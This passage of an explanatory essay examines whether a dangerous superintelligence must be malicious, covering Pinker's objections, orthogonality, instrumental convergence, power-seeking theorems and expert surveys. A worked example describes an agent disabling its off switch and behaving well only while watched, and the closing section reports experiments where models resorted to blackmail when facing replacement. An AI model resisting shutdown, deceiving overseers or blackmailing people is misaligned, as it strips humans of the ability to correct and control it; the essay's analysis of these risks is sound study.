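# Must a dangerous superintelligence be malicious, and do doom scenarios assume its powers?

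## The two objections and the argument they answer

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since the 1950s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have warned that such a system could escape human control and kill everyone, or leave humanity with no further say over its future. Critics often raise two objections. The first is that the warning depends on the machine hating people, and that nobody has explained why a computer would hate anything. The second is that the people who give the warning assume the machine has unlimited power and never show how a program running in a data centre would acquire it.

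The two objections target different parts of the argument. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with safety guarantees, states the argument briefly. It argues that humans are the most powerful species on the planet mainly because they are the best at devising and carrying out complex plans. So if an AI system were substantially more intelligent than humans, and its aims did not match theirs, human interests would be marginalized.

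This argument requires both that the AI would act in ways disastrous for people (the motive premise) and that it could overcome their resistance (the capability premise), so critics need to defeat only one premise. Danger depends on motive and capability together. An airline pilot could crash the plane but doesn't want to, and a passenger who wants to crash it is not much of a danger if he can't get into the cockpit. Let M be the event that a superintelligence pursues something disastrous for people, and C the event that it can overcome their resistance. The chance of catastrophe by this route is P(M) × P(C given M), which is never larger than either factor. Anyone who puts one factor at one in a hundred must therefore put the chance of catastrophe by this route at one in a hundred or less, whatever the other factor is.

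In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already stated both premises in a single sentence, which Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. He wrote that the makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals whose pursuit would wipe out the human race, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". The mistake supplies the motive premise. The capability premise rests entirely on the word "assuming", and here the objectors have a point, because Bostrom openly stipulates the power, putting it into the scenario by definition without arguing for it. The 2024 version does better because it offers a reason, that human dominance rests on human planning, though this is an analogy between species and critics dispute it.

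Longer versions of the argument state each premise separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lays out the version that another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, proposed in 2022. Some systems will outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion. They will pursue goals consistently over long periods, and they will be aware of what they are. Some will have goals that diverge from human ones, and will seek power to achieve them. The premises mention neither hatred nor omnipotence, although "tasks that bring power" leaves open how much power, and how quickly.

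### Pinker's two fallacies

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker states the two objections together most clearly in *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. In his account, people who fear AI imagine intelligence as a potion that creatures possess in different amounts. They reason that humans have more of it than animals and have used it to domesticate or exterminate them, so an AI with even more would do the same to humans. Pinker thinks this makes about as much sense as worrying that jet planes, which have surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

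Pinker calls the first fallacy "a confusion of intelligence with motivation". Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans combine reasoning with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources because their brains evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. An engineered system doesn't have that evolutionary history. It could just as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker had already made this half of his case, which disputes the motive premise, in 2015.

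Pinker's second objection is to the capability premise. He says it is a fallacy to treat intelligence as a "boundless continuum of potency" that can solve any problem and attain any goal. He sees it instead as a collection of gadgets, each holding knowledge about how to do particular things in a particular domain. Unlike Laplace's demon, the imaginary being that can compute the future of the universe because it knows the position and momentum of every particle, a real thinker has to find things out by proposing explanations and testing them, one domain at a time. A faster processor does not speed up the real-world events those tests depend on, and reading the whole internet would not help enough, because it is a finite body of data. Pinker borrows an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, in which an AI that instantly designs a better chip for itself must still get the chip manufactured,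 in a plant that needs energy, materials from all over the world and highly specialised equipment. Without human cooperation, a power-hungry AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat".

It also puts the word "superintelligence" in doubt. If intelligence is a box of gadgets, there may be no single scale on which a machine could pass humans, and Pinker calls the related idea of artificial general intelligence (an AI with roughly human breadth) "barely coherent". Some of his opponents partly agree. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report that takes the risk seriously, admits that IQ tests are a poor guide to non-human minds and describes a proposed universal measure on which the same agent can score high in one environment and low in another. But the definition given above requires only that a system beat the best people at nearly every task, taken one at a time, which needs no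 single scale and which a large enough box of gadgets could do.

The first fallacy damages the motive premise less than it seems to. In a conversation with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2020 as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*, Pinker remarked that he and Russell probably agreed that having intelligence does not by definition imply having certain goals. Russell is among the best-known people who give the warning, and they already have a name for a strong form of this idea, the orthogonality thesis. Pinker's point refutes anyone who thinks that intelligence brings a lust for domination, but it gives no assurance that an AI's goals will be good for people.

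Pinker also addresses a newer fear that doesn't depend on malice, in which an AI carries out an order literally and causes a disaster. For example, an AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level might flood a town. He argues that such stories refute themselves because they require humans clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but stupid enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to transmute elements but too dim to understand a simple instruction. The objection about testing assumes that people will be cautious, which evidence can support or undermine. The objection about misunderstanding seems weaker, because an AI could understand perfectly well that the town would drown and flood it anyway if it gave those deaths no weight. Pinker adds that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. That may be true, but an AI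 would have to have protecting the townspeople among its goals before it could balance that against the others.

His later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* repeats both objections and adds that the prophets of doom underrate norms and institutions, which he thinks shape societies far more than technology does. The essays' claims about the AI of their day are now dated. In 2018 Pinker knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, but Kasirzadeh names OpenAI and Google DeepMind as laboratories that openly discuss developing it. Pinker's two objections do not depend on his 2018 remark.

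### Five sources of harm

"The machine hates us" is one explanation of harm among several. At least five deserve separate names, and each has ordinary human cases.

Malice is wanting harm to others for its own sake, as when a man poisons his neighbour's roses because he wants her to be miserable. Instrumental harm is harm that someone does knowingly as a means to some other goal. A burglar with no grudge against the night watchman ties him up to get at the safe. Indifference means giving no weight to others' welfare, so that harm to them does not count against a plan. A road crew flattens an anthill because the motorway goes there. Incompetent error is harm done by mistake, as when a nurse who means well misreads a decimal point and gives a patient ten times the dose. Finally, a malicious human user can do harm with a tool that works as its maker intended, as an arsonist does with a cigarette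 lighter.

Two broader terms, misalignment and misuse, overlap with these categories. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. A misaligned system might do harm out of malice, as a means to another goal, or through indifference. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, and it doesn't require any fault in the system. An aligned system that nobody misuses can still cause harm by mistake.

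Critch (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sorts imagined cases in which AI kills nearly everybody into five groups by who intended the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. Even an AI that intends the killing need not be malicious, because it may kill purely as a means to something else. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question and list organisational failure and competitive haste alongside misalignment and misuse as ways a catastrophe could begin.

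Writers on the subject often confuse indifference with instrumental harm. Eden gives three examples of indifference: people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to, and builders destroy anthills. Only the anthill is a pure case. Confining and killing pigs is how people get bacon, and killing mink was how hunters got pelts, so the harm in both cases is a means to an end. Indifference there means only that concern for the animals doesn't hold people back. The distinction matters for prediction because an agent that harms people only as a side effect might leave them alone once they move out of the way, while one that has a use for them, or a reason to remove them, will not.

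### Who has claimed what

The idea of an evil machine comes mostly from fiction. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI, traces the first recognition of the danger to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and the playwright Karel Čapek in 1920. Film made the machine crueller, as in *Terminator*, where the AI Skynet sends robots to gun people down in the street.

The scientists who took up the subject did not rely on machines hating people. Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, said in 1951 that once machines could think, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He credited Butler with the idea, but his own reason was that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* recounts that he thought the prospect "remote" though "not astronomically remote". Norbert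 Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), worried about mistaken purposes. In his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* he compared a learning machine to the djinnee of the tales, which is under no obligation to decide as its owner would have decided. By 1960 he was writing about how difficult it is to make sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one people really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added the element of speed. He argued that machines clever enough to improve themselves would find further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind, a process he called the intelligence explosion, according to the summary by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Turing's and Good's arguments are therefore about capability, while Wiener's is about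 motive.

The most quoted sentence on the subject comes from a chapter by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Readers usually take this as the classic statement of indifference, and it is, but the harm it describes is also instrumental, since the AI would use the atoms as raw material. In a less well-known passage just before it, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that acquires molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds with single atoms, within about a week and can then rearrange all the matter in the solar system. The best-known answer to the malice objection therefore relies on the kind of power that, according to the other objection, doom scenarios assume without justification.

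Yudkowsky is open about this. He says that the one-week route is only something he has thought of, and he defends granting the AI everything by calling absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption". An engineer who wants to know whether a design is safe should ask what it would do if nothing could stop it, because a design that would hurt people in that case is faulty. This is a sensible rule for testing designs, but it is not evidence that an AI would obtain such power, so it is a mistake to read it as a forecast.

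People who warn about superintelligence have long complained that critics attack a claim nobody makes, that it would be malicious. Émile Torres (2017) answered one such critic, Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic*, in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Shermer had argued that an "evil" superintelligence would need emotions such as vengefulness, which no programmer would bother to include, and had quoted Pinker's 2015 remarks in support. Torres replied that "no serious AI expert is worried about an 'evil' superintelligence takeover", and compared humanity to an ant colony on land where people want a suburb. Eden, summing up several years of conferences and a volume of essays with rebuttals, likewise reports that nearly all careful authors reject the idea of a robot uprising and that critics often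 attack film plots.

The complaint is fair when applied to Shermer but only partly fair when applied to Pinker, because his 2018 essay goes on to discuss the flooded town and the paper clips. Torres's own examples also vary in quality. As Torres points out, a bulldozer with its throttle wedged open wrecks things without any feelings, but it does not plan, and it stops at the first solid obstacle. The heat-seeking missile, which Torres takes from the scholar Olle Häggström, is a better example because it corrects its course toward a target and feels nothing.

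None of these authors claims that a superintelligence would necessarily be malicious, so the narrow complaint stands. Bostrom wrote of a mistake, and Yudkowsky explicitly ruled out hatred. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes closest. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) ranks "an AI made malevolent on purpose" as the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a deliberate designer can include every other kind of fault as well. But this is a claim about what somebody might build, and the same paper places most AI systems near the middle of a range from completely benign to completely evil. Torres's broader sentence goes too far, since Yampolskiy had worried about an evil AI in print two years earlier.

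### Must it be malicious, could it be, and would it matter?

Much of the disagreement comes from treating these questions as one. Pinker, Russell, Torres and Yudkowsky would all agree that a dangerous superintelligence need not be malicious.

A superintelligence could still be malicious if intelligence can go with almost any goal, since cruelty is one such goal. Pinker argues that intelligence does not necessarily bring a lust for power, but this doesn't rule out a system that acquires one by accident or is deliberately given one. He concedes that one can imagine a malevolent and tamper-proof doomsday computer, and his advice is "Don't build one". That is excellent advice, but Yampolskiy worries about the people who won't take it.

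Whether a superintelligence is malicious could affect how many people it kills, though it would make no difference to those who die, just as the builders' lack of ill will makes no difference to Torres's ants. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live all over the world in very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why none of them would survive or adapt. Malice would be one explanation, because an agent that wants people dead has a reason to search for the last survivors. An indifferent agent has no such reason, so it would have to kill everyone as a by-product of something else or find that survivors were in its way.

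*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes how harm that an AI causes as a by-product could reach everyone. Human life depends on a narrow set of physical, chemical and biological conditions, and many kinds of large-scale change would break one of them if they went on long enough. People already alter the planet through industry without meaning anyone harm. But the argument concerns a "prepotent" AI, defined as one that can transform the human habitat at least as much as humanity has and that humanity cannot stop, so it assumes great power from the start. A spiteful agent can do damage with small means if it chooses its targets well, whereas an agent that kills everyone without caring either way has to act on a planetary scale. Dropping malice from the argument therefore makes the premise about motive easier to believe but requires a stronger premise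 about capability.

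## Arguments about motive: can harm come without malice?

Arguments that a superintelligence could do something terrible without malice usually rest on two claims. The first is that it could have almost any goal. The second is that almost any goal would give it reasons to want the same few things, some of which people also need.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the first claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. That skill serves any end, just as a chemist's training is equally useful for making medicines and poisons. So a superintelligence could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom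 allows a few exceptions. A very dim system might not be able to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis challenges both the expectation that a superintelligence would be cruel and the expectation that it would be kind, since it allows for a sadist as well as Pinker's obliging shmoos. Bostrom says that people might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but he thinks it would probably be easier to build one that cares only about the digits of pi.

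Showing that hostile AI is possible doesn't show that it is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains of a "switcheroo" in which writers defend orthogonality as a claim about what is possible in theory and then use it as if hostile AI were likely. Bostrom's footnotes avoid this by limiting the thesis to logical possibility. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) describes the extra assumption in the classic arguments, that an AI's ultimate goal is a random draw from all possible goals, very few of which are compatible with human survival. But engineers don't choose goals at random, and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists this point among the standard objections.

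A better reason to expect bad goals comes from AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, which doesn't depend on malice, despite its title. Nobody can write down the goals of even one human being, and nobody has a reliable procedure for giving a powerful AI system a particular goal. Some ruinous goals are also commercially attractive. A system whose only objective was to raise a company's revenue might be very valuable to the company for a while, but if it were powerful enough, it would gather resources without limit and break any law when the penalty was small enough. AI Impacts judges the overall argument "suggestive but not watertight", and gives a reason for doubt that seems right. People already differ considerably in what they want, and imperfect training might still produce an AI whose goals fall within that human range. Nobody knows how far outside that range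 a goal must be to cause a catastrophe.

### Would it see that killing is wrong?

A mind that much better than ours might also be better at ethics. If there are objective moral facts, as moral realists believe, a superintelligence might discover them and act accordingly.

Bostrom replies that the kind of intelligence he means doesn't include moral insight. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way except when they fall on a Tuesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, an agent could be superb at getting what it wants while lacking whatever faculty grasps moral facts. Bostrom also doesn't need David Hume's doctrine that beliefs alone can never motivate anybody. Even if a moral belief does motivate an agent to some degree, a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh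 it.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this narrow definition of intelligence creates a problem for the doom argument. On their reading, the argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They take the first premise to be about general intelligence, meaning human intelligence raised to a higher level, but think the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

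Müller and Cannon then try to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument, but find that neither meaning works. A generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, so the second premise looks doubtful. A purely instrumental system might be like today's Go programs, which play better than any human but endanger nobody because they take no account of anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider what else in the world affects its chances of winning. Believers in the doom argument suppose that a vastly improved version, which Müller and Cannon call AlphaGo+++, could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon question why a machine that can work out what is relevant to its goal would stop before asking whether the goal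 is any good.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that the machine could question its goal but says that it would have no reason to change it. The machine needs a standard to decide whether one goal is better than another, and its standard is the goal it already holds. If a machine built to make paperclips considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems, it will work out which choice leads to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be to keep its current goal. Greater intelligence also makes the machine less likely to hold false beliefs. If "better" means "more games of Go won", then keeping a promise is not better, other things being equal, and a sufficiently clever Go machine won't believe that it is.

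In exceptional cases, an agent has reason to change its final goals, and Häggström gives a good example. A stronger AI captures the paperclip machine and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the machine rewrites its own goal. If the machine agrees, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The machine agrees at once because this protects the paperclips. Bostrom lists less dramatic reasons, such as gaining the trust of partners who can inspect the agent's goals.

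All this assumes that a moral fact could not motivate the machine by itself, and Häggström admits that his reasoning here is a little circular. The moral realist's objection succeeds only if an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and learning it compels the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. The third looks especially demanding because people often seem to do things they know are wrong, although some philosophers would say that such people don't really know it.

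Even a superintelligence that is moral, and not merely free of malice, might not spare us. Bostrom, as Häggström points out, has considered what would follow if the true morality said to maximise pleasure. The machine would have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as ethically the best outcome, though they don't endorse that view.

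Müller and Cannon are right that a system able to reflect on its goals might not keep them. Humans, the only general intelligences anyone has studied closely, sometimes change theirs. But the objection works only if reflection reliably leads to goals that are good for people, and the human case is weak evidence for that because humans start out with human sympathies. Part of the danger also remains, since Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

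### Why a paperclip maker would want everything else

The second claim appears earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argues that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers took special care. It would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program these tendencies. The robot has a reason to stay on, for example, because it can't play chess while it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily explains this to his friends. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, and that having copies of itself in different places would make losing any one of them matter less.

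Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that agents with very different final goals will often seek the same means. His list of these means is preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and gaining resources. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though most have good reason to file one, whatever else they want from life.

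Bostrom's best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, which he had already used in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips need matter and energy, so the machine always has a use for more of both. It has reasons to get rid of people, because they use land and power that could go to making paperclips, their bodies are raw material, and they might try to shut it down. Because the machine gives their welfare no weight, it has no reason to spare them, and getting rid of them would be instrumental harm in the sense defined earlier.

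Giving an agent a smaller goal doesn't obviously make it safer. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using spare resources to check the count, and then to check its checks, because each test makes it slightly more certain. He adds that this happens only if further checking has no relevant downside for the agent. An agent with even a mild preference for not wasting effort will eventually stop.

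The argument also depends on the machine's circumstances. Bostrom's strongest version concerns a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can acquire resources easily. He says that agents that lack the technology, or that compete with others of similar power, may often find that expansion isn't worthwhile. This matters for the objection that doom scenarios assume a superintelligence's powers. Instrumental convergence gives a machine a reason to want resources, but its choice between seizing and buying them depends on whether seizing them would work. A paperclip maximiser that expected to lose a war with humanity might well buy what it needed instead.

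### A worked example: the off switch

Suppose that an agent scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing, and that there is a 10% chance somebody will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, it is certain to finish, but the time and effort lower its score by 0.01, leaving 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. An agent that maximizes its expected score will therefore disable the switch, whether its task is to cure malaria or to sort socks.

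Suppose the agent also loses *k* points for tampering with the switch. Disabling it is then worth 0.99 − *k*, so the agent prefers to leave it alone whenever *k* is greater than 0.09. The choice therefore depends on what else the agent values. Omohundro allows for this by describing his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

A small penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty has to grow with the value of the task. If finishing the task is worth 100 instead of 1, leaving the switch alone is worth 90 and disabling it is worth 99.99 − *k*, so the penalty has to exceed 9.99. If a designer sets the penalty with small tasks in mind, it will be far too low for large ones.

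The risk of getting caught works in much the same way. In the original task with no penalty, people might notice tampering with probability *q* and then stop the agent for good. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.99 − *q*, so a chance of detection above 9% is enough to deter the agent. Until people stop watching, an agent deterred like this behaves exactly like one that objects to tampering. Bostrom ends his paper on a similar worry. A machine might cooperate with people because that is the best way to get its digits of pi, but its behaviour would change at once if it came to expect more digits from a world without people.

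### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the intuition behind the off switch in their 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. They define a state's power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards.

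In the simplest case, an agent faces a fork in the road. If it turns left, it ends up in a single final state, "off". If it turns right, it can reach any one of three other final states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is on the right. An agent that always goes for the highest reward will therefore turn right in three quarters of the cases, whatever the four rewards are. With 999 final states on the right, it would turn right in 999 cases out of 1,000.

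The theorems extend this counting argument to larger environments where the options that follow one choice include a copy of all the options that follow the other, plus some more. There, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the best policy keeps the larger set of options open. "Off" is usually one state among many, so the best policy tends to avoid it. The results about shutdown apply to agents that give the distant future nearly as much weight as the present.

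The proofs are sound, but the assumptions are strong. The agent knows exactly how its world works, can always see what state it is in, and never makes a mistake. More importantly, "most" means most possible rewards, not most of the rewards that developers would choose or the goals that training would produce. A reward that makes "off" the best state is counted among the 24, and a developer is free to pick it. The argument therefore still treats goals as if they were drawn at random. Turning right at the fork also doesn't hurt anybody. The theorems show that options are useful to most agents, but it takes a further argument to show that the agents would get their options by taking them away from people.

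The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on that last step. In his paper *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, he raises five challenges to the leading theorems of this kind and doubts that the theorems support the fear that artificial agents would disempower humanity.

J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, tested Bostrom's list in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024). He supposed that an agent's desires were selected at random and used decision theory to work out which choices it would be more likely to make. He found that the agent would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later. He did not find a bias toward the other items on the list, and he concluded that the biases he found give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. AI Frontiers summarises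 his verdict as finding some "grains of truth" in the convergence thesis.

One item on the list, self-improvement, is open to question. The same article describes an argument by Peter Salib, who co-wrote it, that a rational AI might not want to improve itself. Building a more capable successor would be risky, because the AI couldn't be sure that the successor would share its goals. An AI that had not solved the alignment problem would have the same reason for caution that people have now.

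Defenders of instrumental convergence can accept most of this criticism, because their argument requires only that some agents be dangerous, not all. But the criticism does undermine the claim in many versions of the doom argument that catastrophe is the "default" outcome, because a bias in one direction is well short of a default.

### Too clever to misunderstand?

Pinker goes further and calls doom scenarios "self-refuting", because he thinks the paperclip story does not make sense. In the Popular Science extract, he also mocks versions in which an AI asked to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips or covers the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. He says that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, and that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "grab the waiter" by picking up the head waiter and holding him over its head.

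This criticism is fair when the story is told as a misunderstanding, but the story doesn't need one. An accountant who finds a loophole in the tax code understands what the legislators intended, and uses the loophole anyway because his job is to reduce the bill. Likewise, training might give a machine a goal its makers didn't intend, and knowing this would give it no reason to correct the goal. Häggström makes the same point with the Go machine, which could work out that killing everybody violates the Ten Commandments and reply that what it cares about is winning at Go.

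Pinker's objection has aged better than one might expect on the separate question of how often training would leave such a gap. In the old scenarios, engineers wrote a goal into a machine as a formula. Today's large language models learn from human text, and AI Frontiers observes that they behave in broadly human ways and don't appear to maximise anything. It is hard to imagine one using up the world's resources to keep recounting the paperclips it had fetched for a user. When a developer trains a system to do what its users mean, some of the understanding that Pinker talks about becomes part of the system's goal.

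However, the same article notes that reasoning models go through a second phase of training, which rewards them for correct answers to problems in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. This is closer to how AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, learned its strange and effective style of play. More of this training could move systems away from the human pattern. Researchers can test whether models that understand an instruction also care about its purpose, and in some of these tests models have resorted to blackmail.

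On testing, Pinker quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it "building bridges." But inspecting a bridge doesn't change how it performs, whereas an agent that leaves its off switch alone because people are watching would pass the test.

### One goal or many?

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a long essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses" appears in a data centre around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, all more capable than any Nobel laureate. His first worry is what such a country would want. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quoted the essay at length and replied to it in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

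Amodei doesn't accept that such systems would inevitably seek power. He thinks people who say so mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. He also thinks they tacitly assume that an AI model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, while his company sees more complicated behavior in practice.

Amodei keeps a weaker version of the risk. He argues that training will produce some strange behaviours, and that some of these will be coherent, persistent and destructive, especially as systems take on longer tasks. A model might imitate the AIs in science fiction, conclude on ethical grounds that humanity should be eliminated, or adopt a personality that seeks power. Amodei says the risk doesn't depend on one specific story, because the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability is dangerous enough. This version doesn't require malice,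 but it leaves more room for it than the paperclip story does, since a personality learned from fiction could include a villain's motives. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad behaviours makes it broadly hostile, suggest that this is a practical concern.

Amodei's critics say he has attacked a position nobody holds. Yudkowsky, whose reply Mowshowitz reproduces, says the number of goals makes no difference. He says writers gave the imaginary machine one goal to make the explanation easier, and a machine that wanted paperclips, staples and giant mechanical clocks would behave in the same way. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for nearly any set of goals, and especially useful to an agent that isn't yet sure what it wants. He thinks a machine guided by an ideal of virtue, or by rules, could also conclude that it ought to become more powerful.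 Harlan Stewart, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, objects to where Amodei puts the burden of proof, because he thinks a company with a potentially world-ending project should have to show that it is safe, rather than leaving critics to prove that it is deadly.

Yudkowsky is right that a hundred goals that give no weight to people are no safer than one. But which goals a system has matters a great deal. In the off-switch example, adding a sufficiently strong objection to tampering reverses the agent's choice. A system that has absorbed a wide mix of human concerns is more likely to have something like that objection than a system that cares only about paperclips.

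People also disagree about whether a capable agent has to follow its incentives at all. Most people know that more money would help them with almost anything they want to do, yet they don't spend every waking hour trying to get rich, because habit and upbringing have given them other things to attend to. A programming assistant might likewise write the program it was asked for and never consider that controlling the world's computers would help. AI Impacts makes a similar observation about horses, which have aims of their own and are very useful but don't pursue any objective with zeal. Mowshowitz expects that a sufficiently advanced AI would get over its psychological complexity and act more or less optimally, as he thinks people do when they become expert enough at something. Most of his disagreement with Amodei is about this prediction, which concerns systems that don't yet exist.

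A powerful AI could do harm even if its motives were fully human. AI Frontiers points out that humans themselves fight wars, partly because they compete for scarce resources and can't be sure of each other's intentions. People and AI systems could end up in the same position. AI Frontiers proposes giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and bring some kinds of lawsuits, so that both sides would gain more from cooperation than from violence.

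### People as the source of malice

The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2025 that human misuse of AI is a graver danger than an AI with bad goals of its own. His view is attractive because, unlike every argument so far, it doesn't require an explanation of where a machine would get a harmful motive. Many people in history have wanted to kill in large numbers, and such a person would need only a capable machine that follows instructions. Yampolskiy ranked AI made malevolent on purpose as the most dangerous kind. He also thinks it is the strongest answer to sceptics, because showing that a particular accident won't happen doesn't rule out someone deliberately building a malevolent AI.

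Amodei lists two kinds of misuse among his worries, misuse by terrorists and other people who want to destroy things, and misuse by dictators or companies that want to seize power. Mowshowitz comments on the second that if a system can take over the world, so can anyone who can control the system.

The same remark shows the limit of Huemer's ranking. A would-be tyrant can misuse a superintelligence only if it obeys him. If developers learn to make such systems reliably obedient, misuse becomes the greater danger, because any bad intentions that remain will be human. If they don't, the tyrant can't control the system either and is in as much danger as everyone else. Huemer's ranking is easier to accept for today's systems, which are far weaker and which people can usually control. For a superintelligence, the answer depends on whether alignment research succeeds, which nobody knows yet.

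### What AI researchers think

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and the results give some idea of how far these arguments have persuaded the field. One question quoted Stuart Russell's statement of the problem. Russell says the concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He argues that a machine's objective may not match human values, and that a sufficiently capable machine will try to keep itself running and acquire resources so that it can succeed at its task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports that 41% of respondents called this a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field.

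So a majority thought the problem was important, but they didn't necessarily expect it to end in disaster. Many respondents also didn't think work on it was more valuable today than work on other problems in AI.

In a 2025 survey, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts what they knew as well as what they believed. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, and he may be right that some experts dismiss an argument they have never heard. But people who find the subject silly may also choose not to read about it, and if so, teaching them the vocabulary wouldn't change their minds. An expert can also accept the idea without knowing its name. Russell's statement, for example,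 describes instrumental convergence without using the term.

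## Experiments on why AI models cause harm

The arguments so far concern machines that nobody has built. Since 2025, researchers have also tested existing language models in invented situations. Nobody can directly observe a model's or a person's motives, so the most useful experiments change one thing and check whether the harm stops. If a clerk stops falsifying the accounts once his bonus no longer depends on them, he was probably doing it for the bonus.

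### Blackmail

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on "agentic misalignment", in which models working as office assistants with access to email took harmful actions to achieve their goals. In the best-known scenario, which VentureBeat describes, Claude reads a fictional company's emails and learns that an executive named Kyle Johnson is having an affair. It also learns that it is about to be replaced.

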